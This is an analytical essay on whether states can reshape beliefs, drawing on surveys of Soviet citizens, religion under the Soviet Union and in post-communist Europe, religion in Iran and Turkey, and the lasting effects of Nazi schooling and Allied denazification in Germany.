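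Alexei Yurchak's *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006) covers the decades between Stalin's death and the mid-1980s. Official language became so fixed in this period that Komsomol secretaries put together speeches from old ones. Members raised their hands to approve resolutions they hadn't listened to, then got on with their studies, friendships and rock music. Many of the people Yurchak interviewed found the meetings empty but sincerely valued education, friendship and concern for others, which they thought of as socialist values. He does not think their outward conformity concealed dissent. He relied heavily on educated city people recalling the period after it had ended, so nostalgia may have affected their accounts.

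These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different people and decades. A young man in 1932 could plausibly believe that he was helping to build a new world, but his grandson, hearing the same slogans in 1978, had seen the result. Over those years the state kept outward conformity nearly intact while the conviction behind it faded away.

### Levada's survey

The sociologist Yuri Levada lost his teaching post for political reasons around 1970, but under Mikhail Gorbachev he was able to survey the country openly. Between 1989 and 1991 his team asked 2,700 people across the Soviet Union more than 100 questions about work, family, religion, love and politics, as Gestwa recounts in *Der Homo Sovieticus und der Zerfall des Sowjetimperiums* (2013). Titkov's *The Spectre of the Soviet Man* (2019) reproduces some of the wording. One question asked people to choose between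 an easier job with more free time, a small but secure wage, high pay for hard work without guarantees, and a business of their own. Another asked whether the state had given people everything, whether they owed it nothing, or whether they should become free and make it serve them.

Fewer than a quarter of respondents said being Soviet made them proud, and Gestwa reports that Marxism-Leninism had hardly any support left. But the idea of an equal society was still popular. Around 60 per cent thought that most Soviet people could not survive without constant state care, and 45 per cent chose the small, secure wage. Some respondents may have exaggerated their contempt for the Soviet label, since by 1989 Soviet people were popularly called *sovok*, which also means "dustpan".

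Levada's team summed up the "simple Soviet man" in four traits: isolation from the outside world, reliance on a fatherly state, a belief in equality combined with acceptance of rank, and an imperial outlook. The early publications also mentioned cunning and doublethink, but Titkov shows that these became central only around 1999 and 2000. In The Moscow Times' *The Evolution of Homo Sovieticus to Putin's Man*, Lev Gudkov, who took over Levada's polling centre after his death, describes the later version as someone who shows loyalty in public rituals, gets round the authorities where he can, trusts only those close to him and really cares about his home and family. The label *Homo sovieticus*, which the émigré writer Alexander Zinoviev made famous, had always been a joke about the official ideal.

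Levada thought that only one generation had ever been fully Soviet, the people who started their adult lives in the early 1930s and ran the country until the 1950s. Their children had already altered the model, so he predicted, unusually for this field, that the type would fade as that generation died. His team repeated the survey about every five years to track this predicted cohort effect.

Levada later said that he had been wrong and that Soviet man had not gone away. Titkov doubts that the surveys required this conclusion. The 1994 round confirmed the forecast on several points, including people's attachment to the state. In 1999 even more people said they owed the state nothing, or that they should become free and make it serve them. Levada's team had treated the second answer as a sign of a new, un-Soviet outlook. This time Levada read the first answer as an excuse for cheating the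 state, and therefore as Soviet. Titkov objects that almost any answer could count as Soviet, because each of the four traits included its own opposite.

The team's favourite evidence that Soviet man had survived was the share of people who preferred a small, secure wage. It rose from 45 per cent in 1989 to 54 per cent in 1994 and 60 per cent in 1999, then fell to 54 per cent in 2003. But in the 1990s many Russians went months without pay, and people in that position would probably want a secure wage wherever they had grown up.

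Russians' views of Soviet rule have changed too much for upbringing to explain the change. In a 2019 Levada Center survey, 59 per cent of Russians picked the government's concern for common people as typical of the Soviet period. Only 29 per cent had done so in 2008, when more of the population had lived under Soviet rule. In 2019, 49 per cent of the youngest, post-Soviet generation picked it too, and they must have got that picture from relatives, schools or television.

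### The quarrel over Homo sovieticus

The political scientist Gulnaz Sharafutdinova thinks scholars should drop the idea of Soviet man. Levada based it on two theories from the 1950s and 1960s. One held that a social system forms the personalities it needs, and the other that totalitarian states have nearly complete control. Most scholars have since abandoned both. Sharafutdinova also finds the argument circular, because Soviet man sustains the authoritarian system that produces him. When the forecast failed, she writes, the team kept the theory, which in effect blamed ordinary Russians for authoritarian rule and excused the elites. In *Was There a “Simple Soviet” Person?* (2019) she prefers the work of Natalya Kozlova, who read personal documents such as family letters to see how individuals made lives for themselves under Soviet rule.

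Gudkov answered some of these points in an interview with Maxim Trudolyubov. He said Soviet man is an abstraction, like the ideal gas in physics, and no real person matches him exactly. The type fits roughly 30 to 40 per cent of Russians, and some of its features appear in about 60 per cent. It outlived its generation because schools, the army, the media and the political police still teach people to adapt in the same ways. Gudkov accepted that cause and effect run in both directions, which he considers normal in sociology. He denied looking down on the masses and said he tries to see Soviet man in himself.

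Gudkov is right that describing a feedback loop is not a fallacy, since two institutions can prop each other up. But his percentages are hard to test, because the project never published a rule for deciding who counts as Soviet. Trudolyubov suggested that Russians avoid protests because protesting is dangerous. Gudkov replied that they have absorbed a taboo on politics, and that his interviews show this rather than fear. But frightened people might not admit to fear, so the interviews can't settle the question. In the Moscow Times piece, Gudkov said that Russians respond to their circumstances and would behave differently if those changed, which is close to what his critics believe.

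The project also lacked a proper comparison with people elsewhere. Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov made one in 1990, asking people in Moscow and New York the same questions by telephone. The two groups gave broadly similar answers about fair prices, inequality and rewards for hard work. Muscovites were not typical of the Soviet Union, but one would have expected a wider gap after seventy years of socialist teaching.

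### The parts of the ideal that took hold

The party was most successful at shaping what people expected of the state. Refugees in 1950, emigrants in 1976 and Soviet citizens in 1989 all thought the state should look after people or run major industries, and equality remained popular even after the official ideology had collapsed. Respect for education took hold as well, though it also spread in countries without a communist youth league like the Komsomol.

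The duties in the 1961 code did much worse. By the early 1980s families produced about a quarter of the country's farm output on private plots that made up some 3 per cent of the farmland. The plots specialised in valuable produce and often used feed from the collective farms, so the figures exaggerate the difference in effort, but people were plainly not giving their best work to the collective. Nor did they look after public property, and taking things home from work was common in the late Soviet period. The brotherhood of peoples also failed in much of the country, where national movements spread rapidly as soon as Gorbachev allowed them.

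Life in the collective may even have encouraged individualism, the opposite of what the party wanted. The sociologist Oleg Kharkhordin was puzzled to find so many young individualists in Russia in the early 1990s, given the country's collectivist reputation. He traced them to everyday Soviet practices that made people account for themselves in front of the group. He argued that people learned from this to examine and shape their own characters, and also what to hide from the group. This explanation is hard to test, but it fits Gudkov's portrait of a person who performs for the collective and lives for his family.

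## Can a modern state remove religious belief, or restore it?

The Communist Party wanted the new Soviet man to live without God. It created a mass organisation and set a deadline for achieving this, and in 1937 it asked every adult in the country about religion. Since 1979 Iran's rulers have used schools and police to try to make people more devout. Surveys help to judge these projects because they can separately measure affiliation (the religion people say they belong to), belief (for instance in God) and practice (such as going to services).

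### The campaign for a godless country

Early Bolsheviks expected religion to give way easily because they thought churches depended on state support and would collapse without it (Froese 2008, *Dreams of Secularization*). After 1917 the new government seized church property, and during the civil war Bolshevik forces and armed gangs killed many priests, monks and nuns. Religion survived, so the party tried persuasion as well. From the mid-1920s it backed the League of the Militant Godless, whose members gave lectures and sold anti-religious newspapers.

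The League, led by Emelian Yaroslavsky, reported 87,000 members in 1926 and 5.67 million in 1932, according to Froese's *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (2004). The Communist Party had only about 1.8 million members in 1932, so many people in the League were probably members in name only. The League planned a million local cells, including one for every factory, school and collective farm, and aimed to make Soviet society completely secular by 1937.

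Officials closed churches faster than the League could win converts. Froese's figures show working Orthodox churches falling from 54,000 in 1914 to 39,000 in 1928 and 4,200 in 1941, a drop of 92%. *Patterns of Religious Change in Postsoviet Russia* (Krindatch, 2004) counts parishes instead, and reports a drop of 96%, from 77,800 in 1917 to 3,100 in 1941.

Schools taught atheism in all kinds of lessons. One grammar exercise had pupils recite that a mullah doesn't understand the Koran he reads aloud and takes money for reading it. For homework, some children had to try to convert a relative to atheism. Propagandists put holy water under microscopes and dug up the bodies of saints to show that they had decayed. The government also introduced a six-day week, partly to keep believers at work on Sundays. Much of this didn't have the intended effect. For example, when posters told peasants to choose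 between the cross and the tractor, some fixed crosses to their tractors.

### The census of 1937

On 6 January 1937, the Orthodox Christmas Eve, Soviet census takers asked everyone aged 16 or over about their religion. They had instructions to record what each person believed now and to ignore the faith that person or their parents had officially belonged to before the revolution. Froese credits Yaroslavsky with adding the question, while Corley (1994), in *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, follows Russian historians who attribute it to Stalin. That morning, *Pravda* told readers to expect very few believers.

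More than 55 million adults, or 56 per cent, declared themselves believers. About 42 million said they were not, and fewer than a million gave no answer. Women made up 64 per cent of the believers but only 55 per cent of adults. The differences by age were much larger:

| Age in 1937 | Share declaring themselves believers |
|---|---|
| 16–19 | 35% |
| 20–29 | 44% |
| 30–39 | 52% |
| 40–49 | 64% |
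| 50–59 | 78% |
| 60–69 | 88% |
| 70 and over | 93% |

Literacy explains only a little of the difference in belief between old and young. Older people were less likely to be able to read, and illiterate people were more likely to be believers. But even among literate people, believers made up 32 per cent of those aged 16–19 and 87 per cent of those over 70, according to the counts Corley reprints.

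Nobody knows how honest the answers were. There were rumours that the state would tax believers, deport them or throw their children out of school. There were also rumours that a high count would get churches reopened, which gave some people a reason to exaggerate. Fear was probably the stronger influence, especially on young people with studies and careers ahead of them. If so, the true total was higher than 56 per cent and the gap between young and old was narrower.

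The government suppressed the results, both because of what they showed about religion and because the population total revealed how many people had died under Stalin. The head of the census, I. A. Kraval, lost his post in May. A decree annulled the whole count in September, and no later Soviet census asked about religion. The authorities then purged the League for its poor results and attacked the churches again. In 1995 a Russian presidential commission put the number of Orthodox clergy shot in 1937 alone at 85,300. That figure probably includes many lay church workers, because only about 31,000 people had registered in January as clergy or their dependants. Many priests, however, had avoided the label.

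### Two readings of the age gap

The census numbers could mean that belief was dying out with the older generations, in which case someone who reached 18 in 1937 without believing in God would still not believe at 70. The numbers could also mean that people return to faith as they marry, fall ill and bury their parents. The Christian Century's *New study finds aging populations might counteract secularization* describes recent research by Russian scholars that supports such an ageing effect in rich countries.

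The two readings lead to different forecasts for 1990, when the teenagers of 1937 were about 70. For people born after 1921, the cohort forecast assumes that belief fell by about a third with each successive ten-year cohort, a rate found in Soviet research cited by White and McAllister (1997) in *The Politics of Religion in Postcommunist Russia*. The totals below are rough.

| Expected share of believers in 1990 | If belief depends on cohort | If belief depends on age |
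|---|---|---|
| People aged about 70 | 35% | 90% |
| People aged 16–19 | 4% | 35% |
| All adults | 10–15% | about 60% |

Until 1988 the cohort forecast looked right. Vorontsova and Filatov (1994), in *The Changing Pattern of Religious Belief*, report that studies from the late 1970s to 1988 consistently found that 7 to 12 per cent of people were believers. But their own surveys of Russian and other Soviet cities found that 29 per cent believed in God in 1990 and 40 per cent in 1992. National surveys in Russia found 38 per cent in 1991 and 56 per cent in 2008, according to Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014).

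These totals from the early 1990s fall between the two forecasts, but the age pattern fits neither. Both predicted that old people in 1990 would be far more religious than young ones. White and McAllister found that age predicted belief only weakly in 1993. In the 1991 survey, 22 per cent of Russians, and 30 per cent of those under 25, said they had once been atheists but now believed in God (Roanoke Times, *Survey Finds Startling Turn to Religion in Russia*, 1993).

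The best explanation is a period effect from communism's loss of authority, which affected the young most. Fedotenkov (2023), in *Religiosity in Russia*, separated age, cohort and period effects in data from 2011 to 2021 and found that Russians born between 1960 and 1980 were the most religious, with a sharp decline among people born later. Many of the 1960 to 1980 group were in their teens or twenties when communism collapsed. People tended to become more religious in old age, which fits the ageing explanation, but they were also more religious when young than in middle age.

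The 1937 census is only loosely comparable with the later surveys. It covered the whole Soviet Union, including its large Muslim population, and asked whether people considered themselves believers. The later surveys covered Russia or a set of cities and asked about God. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but a fourfold rise in about four years is too large to be explained by the wording of the questions.

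### Hidden faith or new faith?

Froese suggests that many of these people had believed all along and hidden it, which would be preference falsification. Some certainly had, because some of the answers Hungarians gave researchers in 1986 must have been false. Only a little over a quarter said then that they had ever been to church, but two-thirds said in 1991 that they attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey Finds Upsurge in Religious Devotion*.

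The rise in Orthodox affiliation in Russia can't all have come from people revealing a faith they had hidden under Soviet rule. The share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox grew from 31 per cent in 1991 to 72 per cent in 2008, and Pew points out that religious affiliation rose almost as much after 1998 as before. Someone who had secretly been Orthodox under Brezhnev had little reason to keep hiding it until 2008. By then social pressure, which had once discouraged people from calling themselves Orthodox, encouraged it, because being Orthodox had become part of being a respectable Russian.

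Religious practice barely recovered. The share of Russians attending services at least monthly rose from 2 per cent in 1991 to 9 per cent in 1998, then fell to 7 per cent in 2008. In 2008, more people called themselves Orthodox than said they believed in God. Vorontsova and Filatov found that belief in heaven and hell stayed at 12 per cent between 1990 and 1992, while belief in God rose quickly. Only 9 per cent of their respondents got their religious or philosophical views from church or clergy, and far more got them from newspapers, television and novels. According to White and McAllister, a quarter of Russian believers thought St Peter was Russian.

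The Soviet state broke the transmission of religion from parents to children, though it produced few convinced atheists. Froese estimates from people's memories of childhood that by 1970 only about 4 per cent of Russian parents went to church, and only half of those families took their children. A child who never hears a creed explained may grow up with warm feelings about the church but little idea of what it teaches.

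Molteni's *Religious Change among Cohorts in Eastern Europe* (2017) found much the same in twelve formerly communist countries. He counted as believers only people who accepted God, heaven and hell. Churchgoing fell steadily with each birth year from 1930 onwards, while belief fell among those born up to 1955 and rose among those born over the next thirty years. He concludes that the regimes destroyed regular churchgoing but were less successful against private belief.

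Persecution may not fully explain even the collapse of churchgoing. Re: Russia's *Declarative Orthodoxy* (2025) puts Russian attendance today at about the same level as Finland's and Germany's, and Finland's fell that low without the state closing churches or shooting priests. The speed of the Russian decline in the late 1920s is hard to explain without the state, but many of those parishes would probably have emptied by now anyway.

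### Froese's explanation, and three countries that test it

Froese argues that Soviet atheism failed because the state imposed it. He draws on economic theories of religion, according to which a church with a state monopoly neglects ordinary people because it does not need to win them over. He sees Soviet atheism as such a church. Its lecturers often knew little about religion or science and could not answer basic questions. Serious scientists avoided the subject, and only three people defended doctoral dissertations on it between 1957 and 1963. The atheists also attacked claims that few believers made. For example, they thought that Yuri Gagarin's failure to see God from his spacecraft would count against God's existence.

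On this account, persecution backfired by turning people against the persecutors. Yaroslavsky himself told Stalin that religion was like a nail, because the harder you hit it, the deeper it goes.

By Froese's most generous estimate, fewer than a quarter of Russians were atheists under communism, and the share fell to about 5 per cent afterwards. Counting convinced atheists is a severe test of the party's success, a little like judging Lutheran schooling by whether villagers became pious. Someone who stopped praying, never baptised their children and gave religion no thought, but was not a convinced atheist, would count as a failure. Müller and Neundorf (2012), in *The Role of the State in the Repression and Revival of Religiosity*, compared generations across Eastern Europe and concluded that socialist regimes did influence religious belief, but found only a slight revival after communism.

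Imposed atheism succeeded in East Germany, which is evidence against the idea that it fails because it is a monopoly. Most East Germans were Protestants when the communists took power. In 1954 the government revived the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for fourteen-year-olds, as a rival to church confirmation. The churches at first refused to confirm children who took part, but schools and employers pressed families hard, and by 1959 about 80 per cent of the age group went through the ceremony. In a comparison of 30 countries published in 2012, the American sociologist Tom Smith found that 52 per cent of people in the former East Germany did not believe in God, the highest share in the study. The survey took place in 2008, almost two decades after professing atheism had stopped helping people's careers.

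Froese's own article describes a similar case in Soviet Estonia, another Lutheran country, which introduced a secular youth festival in 1957 with 36 participants. Four years later the festival had 7,000, while church confirmations had dropped from 10,000 to 2,730. By 1970 there were fewer than 500 confirmations. Estonians did not return to church in large numbers after independence. In surveys from 1990 to 2010 that Molteni pooled, 77 per cent of Estonians had no religious denomination.

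The Czech figure was 70 per cent. In 1993 only 18 per cent of Czechs trusted the churches, compared with 51 per cent of Russians, according to White and McAllister. But the Czech communists did not start with a devout population, and the Catholic Church they weakened was already losing members. The Habsburg dynasty had imposed Catholicism on a largely Protestant people in the seventeenth century, and many Czech nationalists later saw the Catholic Church as a foreign ruler's church. More than a million people left it in the years after Czechoslovakia became independent in 1918.

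In Poland only 5 per cent of people in Molteni's surveys belonged to no denomination, and churchgoing was far higher than in any of the other eleven countries. During the nineteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country among them, the Catholic Church had helped to keep Polish identity alive. Under communism it again offered an alternative to a government that many Poles considered foreign. The election of a Polish pope in 1978 strengthened the Church further. Poland's communists also persecuted religion less than the Soviet government had, and most parishes kept their churches and priests, so Poland doesn't show that belief can survive persecution as severe as the Soviet Union's.

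Later events partly support the idea that resistance alone kept Polish faith alive. According to the Polish polling institute CBOS, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who practised regularly fell from 69 per cent in 1992 to 23 per cent in 2021. Young Poles left the Church far faster in a free country, where bishops had political influence, than their parents had under a government that wanted them to leave.

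Froese's theory explains the dullness of Soviet atheism, but it doesn't predict which countries would return to religion. *Conclusion*, the summary chapter of a comparative study of religion, finds that the economic market model cannot be confirmed for Eastern Europe. It links the strength of religion in Poland to the other functions it served there. The most important seems to have been supporting national identity. In Russia, calling oneself Orthodox was a way of being Russian after the Soviet Union collapsed. Few East Germans or Czechs depended on a church for their national identity.

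### Iran's attempt to make people devout

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government closed the universities for about three years and removed staff and students it considered un-Islamic. It rewrote school textbooks, taught boys and girls separately and appointed staff to lead prayers and supervise behaviour in schools. Officials screened applicants to teaching posts for piety. From 1983 the law punished women who appeared in public without a headscarf, and patrols enforced the rule with varying strictness. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the patrols had detained over her headscarf, set off months of protest across the country.

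For decades the rules produced outward conformity, and official statistics mostly recorded that. Iran's 2016 census classified 99.5 per cent of the population as Muslim, Phillips reports in Kayhan Life. People who have left Islam have good reason not to say so on a government form, because Iranian judges can treat leaving the religion as a capital crime.

In an early study, the sociologists Abdolmohammad Kazemipur and Ali Rezaei compared a national survey from 2001 with one from 1975, four years before the revolution. Belief was still high, but the comparison suggested that people had moved from organised religion towards a more personal faith. That is nearly the opposite of what a clerical government wants, because personal faith relies less on the clergy.

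### The online surveys and their critics

In June 2020 the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research group in the Netherlands, ran an anonymous online survey about religion. More than 50,000 people took part, about 90 per cent of them in Iran. After weighting, 78 per cent believed in God but only 37 per cent in life after death, and 32 per cent identified as Shia Muslims. About 22 per cent chose no religion and 9 per cent called themselves atheists. Almost 47 per cent said they had stopped being religious.

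GAMAAN spread its survey link through social media, so respondents chose themselves, and people who dislike the government may be keener to click on it and pass it to their friends. The researchers tried to counter this. According to *Iran's secular shift* in The Conversation, Kurdish, Arab and Sufi networks shared the survey, and an assistant persuaded channels loyal to the government to share it too. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the literate adult population. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or city-dwellers, but it can't easily correct for a difference in attitude between graduates who answer and similar graduates who ignore the link.

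The labels respondents chose do not always show what religion they practise. Nearly 8 per cent called themselves Zoroastrians, followers of Iran's main religion before Islam. That share of the population would be several million people, but the 2011 census counted about 25,000, so few of these respondents can be practising Zoroastrians. Many were presumably expressing pride in ancient Iran or dislike of the clergy, and some of those who rejected the label "Shia" may have been doing the same.

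GAMAAN's later reports give some idea of how uneven its raw samples are. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (2025) had 77,216 respondents in Iran but needed such heavy weighting that its effective sample was only 20,492, the number of evenly drawn respondents who would give the same precision. The group's latest survey, GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and [39-Day] War* (2026), recruited people in June 2026 through tools that get round internet censorship. It reports a margin of error of 3 percentage points for 31,450 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of about half a point, so the group allows for some extra error, but no formula can measure how much self-selection adds.

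In-person interviews have the opposite weakness, because Iranians may not trust a stranger at the door. In the World Values Survey of 2017–2022, Iran was in the most religious quarter of 92 countries, those where at least 88 per cent of people called religion important in their lives. By contrast, *The secular-religious divide in Iran*, which analyses GAMAAN's data, found that about half of respondents chose labels such as "atheist", "spiritual" or "belief in God without religion", and notes that telephone and face-to-face surveys had shown far less diversity. The truth probably lies between the two sets of figures, but there is no good way to tell where.

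### What the leaked official surveys add

The Iranian state also studies its citizens' beliefs, and some of its results have leaked. The Arab Gulf States Institute describes a chapter on religion that reached BBC Persian and was based on face-to-face interviews with 15,878 randomly chosen adults from all 31 provinces. Iran International's *Holy irony* (2025) reports that a leaked culture ministry survey found 73 per cent in favour of separating religion from the state. Press reports at the time of the leak put the 2015 figure at about 31 per cent.

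This is stronger evidence than any online poll. The ministry did not want this result, and respondents had reason to give a government interviewer the loyal answer, so the true share may be even higher. But it doesn't show that 73 per cent of Iranians have lost their faith, since a devout person may want the state out of religion because the state has damaged it.

The newest figures also measure support for the government more than belief in God. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, cites GAMAAN's finding that support for the leader and the principles of the revolution fell from 18 per cent in 2022 to 11 per cent in 2024, while 68 per cent opposed keeping the Islamic Republic. It concludes that most Iranians still believe in God but not in rule by clerics. That reading fits both the leaked survey and GAMAAN's 2020 results. The government's prospects of passing on its values are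 poor, since support is this low even though most Iranians have spent all their school years in its classrooms.

The government may not have caused all of this. Literacy rose sharply after the revolution, people moved to cities, and most adults now use social media. The same changes have weakened religious practice in many countries whose governments were not trying to strengthen it.

### Pious generations in Turkey and Russia

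Turkey has tried a milder version of the Iranian project. In 2012 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, said that his party wanted to raise a pious generation. His government expanded the *imam hatip* schools, which combine the ordinary curriculum with religious training. They had about 65,000 pupils in 2002 and more than a million in 2017.

A decade of official encouragement did not make Turkey as a whole more devout. KONDA, a Turkish polling company that interviews people in their homes, found that between 2008 and 2018 the share of people who described themselves as religious fell from 55 to 51 per cent, and the share who said they fasted during Ramadan fell from 77 to 65 per cent. The share of atheists rose from 1 to 3 per cent. These changes are small, and Turkey, like Iran, was still among the most religious countries in the World Values Survey. KONDA's figures are also national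 totals, so we can't tell from them how the religious schools affected their pupils.

Since 2012 Vladimir Putin's government has also tried to restore belief, by making Orthodoxy a large part of its official ideology. Re: Russia reports that the share of Orthodox Russians who go to church more than once or twice a year rose only from 26 to 30 per cent between 2013 and 2025. In an April 2025 poll, people over 60, who grew up in the officially atheist Soviet Union, were the most likely age group to call themselves Orthodox, at 69 per cent. Those aged 18 to 30 were the least likely, at 48 per cent, although they grew up with a president who goes to church on television.

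### What removing and restoring religion have in common

Whether they tried to remove religion or restore it, governments changed public behaviour much more easily than belief. Soviet citizens stayed away from church and Iranian women covered their hair, but this was weak evidence of what they thought. People also came to judge the official creed by the government that promoted it. Being religious became a way to reject communism in Poland, and calling oneself a Zoroastrian may be a way to reject the clergy in Iran.

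But an unpopular government doesn't always drive people towards whatever it opposes. East Germans and Czechs brought down their communist rulers in 1989 and still did not go back to church. By then many had no religious habits to return to, and their parents had none to pass on. A state that wants to remove a faith can stop priests from teaching it and frighten parents, and after forty or fifty years few people are left who know how to teach it. This may be its main advantage over a state that wants to restore faith, which has to find teachers whom children will believe and can't produce them by decree.

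The comparison still makes the atheist governments look more effective than they were. Religious practice was falling across most of industrial Europe during the same decades, including in countries that left the churches alone, so communist governments were pushing for a change that many people were already making. Iran's government, by contrast, has been pushing people toward religion.

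## What did Nazi schooling leave behind, and did Allied re-education undo it?

The Soviet Communist Party had about seventy years to form its new man, and Iran's clerics have had more than forty to make people devout. The Nazis governed Germany for twelve, from 1933 to 1945. The Allies then removed them and tried to reverse what they had taught. Germany is therefore a test both of indoctrinating children and of re-educating a defeated population. People who were children under Hitler lived on in a society that officially rejected his views, and researchers could ask them decades later what they thought.

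### Schools and the Hitler Youth after 1933

In April 1933 a new civil service law let the government dismiss Jewish teachers and political opponents. Within a few years nearly all the remaining teachers belonged to the Nazi teachers' league. Schools had to teach racial biology, give more hours to sport and present history as a struggle between races. New textbooks took years to arrive, but teachers could work the doctrine into almost any lesson. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes an arithmetic problem that called Jews aliens, put their number in 1933 at 499,682 out of 66,060,000 inhabitants, and asked pupils for the percentage. The answer is small, about 0.76 percent, but pupils doing the sum had to take for granted that Jews were aliens.

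The Hitler Youth had roughly 100,000 members at the start of 1933 and more than five million by the end of 1936, after the government banned or absorbed most of its rivals. A December 1936 law claimed all young Germans for it, and from 1939 parents who kept their children out risked a fine or prison. Boys and girls joined at ten and moved to the senior branches at fourteen. Meetings, hikes and camps took up afternoons and weekends that children had spent with their families or a church group.

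### Anti-Semitism half a century later

Racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official training handbook, so attitudes to Jews are a natural place to look for lasting effects. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used the 1996 and 2006 waves of the German General Social Survey, which asked the same seven questions about Jews. The study included only people whose parents and grandparents were German, about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. It scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 the most hostile.

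To count as a committed anti-Semite, a person had to score at least 6 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 4 per cent of respondents met this definition. Voigtländer and Voth also averaged the answers to all seven questions to get a broader measure, which covers matters such as equal rights and having a Jewish neighbour.

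About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Among everyone born outside the 1930s, the share was 3.6 per cent. After controlling for factors such as education, sex and town size, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed anti-Semites. But many of the others were born after 1950, and anti-Semitism was falling from one generation to the next anyway. In a fairer comparison, with only others born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points.

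The typical person differed less. On the broad measure, the 1930s group scored 0.2 points higher than others born before 1950. Judging by the spread of answers, that is a little under 0.2 standard deviations.

Ageing cannot easily explain this pattern, because people born before the 1930s were even older when they took part but were less likely to be committed anti-Semites.

### The effect of older prejudice

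Between 1890 and 1912 several small parties ran for the German parliament on an almost purely anti-Jewish programme. They never won much of the national vote, but they won more than 40 per cent in some districts. A century later, just over 2 per cent of survey respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third of districts where the parties had been weakest, compared with nearly 8 per cent in the third where they had been strongest.

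Being born in the 1930s also made more difference in towns where anti-Semitic parties had won more votes. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that it raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by 4.3 percentage points in a town where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8.3 points in a town where they had averaged 10 per cent.

They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. A simpler possible explanation is that a child in such a town probably had more relatives and teachers who meant what they said about Jews, and fewer who would quietly contradict the lesson. Nazi schooling also seems to have had less effect where the left had been strong. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that in towns where the Social Democrats and Communists had been strongest before 1933,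 people born in the 1920s and 1930s were not significantly more anti-Semitic than others. The Nazis, like the communists who promoted atheism among the Czechs, had the most success where many people were already inclined to agree with them.

### Was it the schooling?

The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much its 1930s generation differed from others. Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and youth groups probably mattered more than the media. Schools changed everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected towns to compare. China's later textbook reform reached different provinces in different years, which allows a much cleaner test.

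The respondents' ages fit the schooling explanation poorly. A child born in 1939 was six at most when the war ended, and hardly anyone born after 1934 was old enough for the Hitler Youth. Voigtländer and Voth answer that even preschool children favour their own group, and that Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, remembered absorbing nationalist lessons at five and six. But their 2012 paper grouped birth years differently, into ten-year bands centred on 1920, 1930 and 1940, and about 7 per cent of people in each band were committed anti-Semites. Many people in the last band, born from 1935 to 1944, never attended a Nazi school, so any who hated Jews must have learned it mostly from their families and neighbours. That hatred could still be a legacy of Nazi rule, passed on at home.

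Men born in the 1920s spent the most years in Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth, yet they were no more likely than other people to be committed anti-Semites, although women of the same age were. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men died after volunteering for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS. They found that fewer men of this age had survived in places with a record of anti-Semitic violence, but the Durango Herald quotes Voth as saying of this explanation, "We can't prove it".

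War deaths could explain all of the missing effect only if committed anti-Semites died at a much higher rate than other men. Suppose that 10 of every 100 men born in the 1920s had become committed anti-Semites, and that a third of the 100 died in the war. For the share of anti-Semites among survivors to fall to 4 per cent, about seven of the 10 must have died, compared with about 26 of the other 90. Roughly a third of the men who served in the Waffen-SS died, so its losses probably account for only part of the missing effect. Women born in the same decade are a better test, because few of them fought.

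War and defeat also affected these children. Many lost fathers or homes, and Nazi propaganda blamed the Jews for the bombing. Voigtländer and Voth found that badly bombed towns are not more anti-Semitic today, even among people born in the 1920s and 1930s. That is good evidence against the bombing as a cause, but it doesn't cover hunger, fleeing home or losing a parent. The persecution itself may also have affected children, apart from anything their teachers told them. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017) found that the expulsion of Jewish professionals did lasting damage to the political attitudes of Germans who were young at the time.

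People schooled after the war had learned which remarks about Jews were unacceptable, so older people may also have been less careful with interviewers. But if that explained the results, people born in the 1910s would have been the most outspoken, and they were not. Growing up under the Nazis seems to have left a minority with a lasting hatred of Jews. There is weaker evidence that lessons and youth groups caused it, rather than parents or the general atmosphere.

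### How many had believed in 1945?

Even among people born in the 1930s, only about one in ten met the strict definition in 1996. Nobody surveyed German children in 1945, so we can't tell how many of them Nazi teaching had persuaded, or how far their views persisted. If 60 per cent held such views at the end of the war, five-sixths of those believers had dropped their views, softened them or learned to hide them by 1996. But the result would be the same 10 per cent if only 12 per cent had held such views and few had changed.

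The definition also leaves out milder prejudice. A quarter of all respondents, of every age, averaged 4 or more on the seven questions.

### Denazification and re-education

*Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* describes the purge that became known as denazification. At Yalta in February 1945 the Allies agreed to destroy the Nazi party and its institutions, and they later sorted the people they put on trial into five categories of responsibility, from "major offender" to "exonerated".

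The Americans went furthest in screening Germans for Nazi pasts. *Democracy and Retribution* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2019) reports that every adult in the American zone had to fill in a questionnaire about any Nazi past, while the British and French required one only from people in senior posts. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports that the Americans searched the records of some 13 million residents and processed about 3.5 million cases. By the start of 1947, they had removed 292,089 people from public office or important private jobs.

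In 1946 the work passed to German tribunals, which could not keep up. They left many of the most serious cases until last, so minor party members received quick and sometimes severe punishment, while important Nazis often escaped it. By 1948 more than 80 per cent of the civil servants whom the Americans had dismissed were back in their jobs. In Wolfratshausen, a Bavarian district where 8,000 of the 40,000 inhabitants had belonged to the party, the district head and his associate stamped every form "nothing prejudicial known" (Biddiscombe, cited in Voigtländer and Voth).

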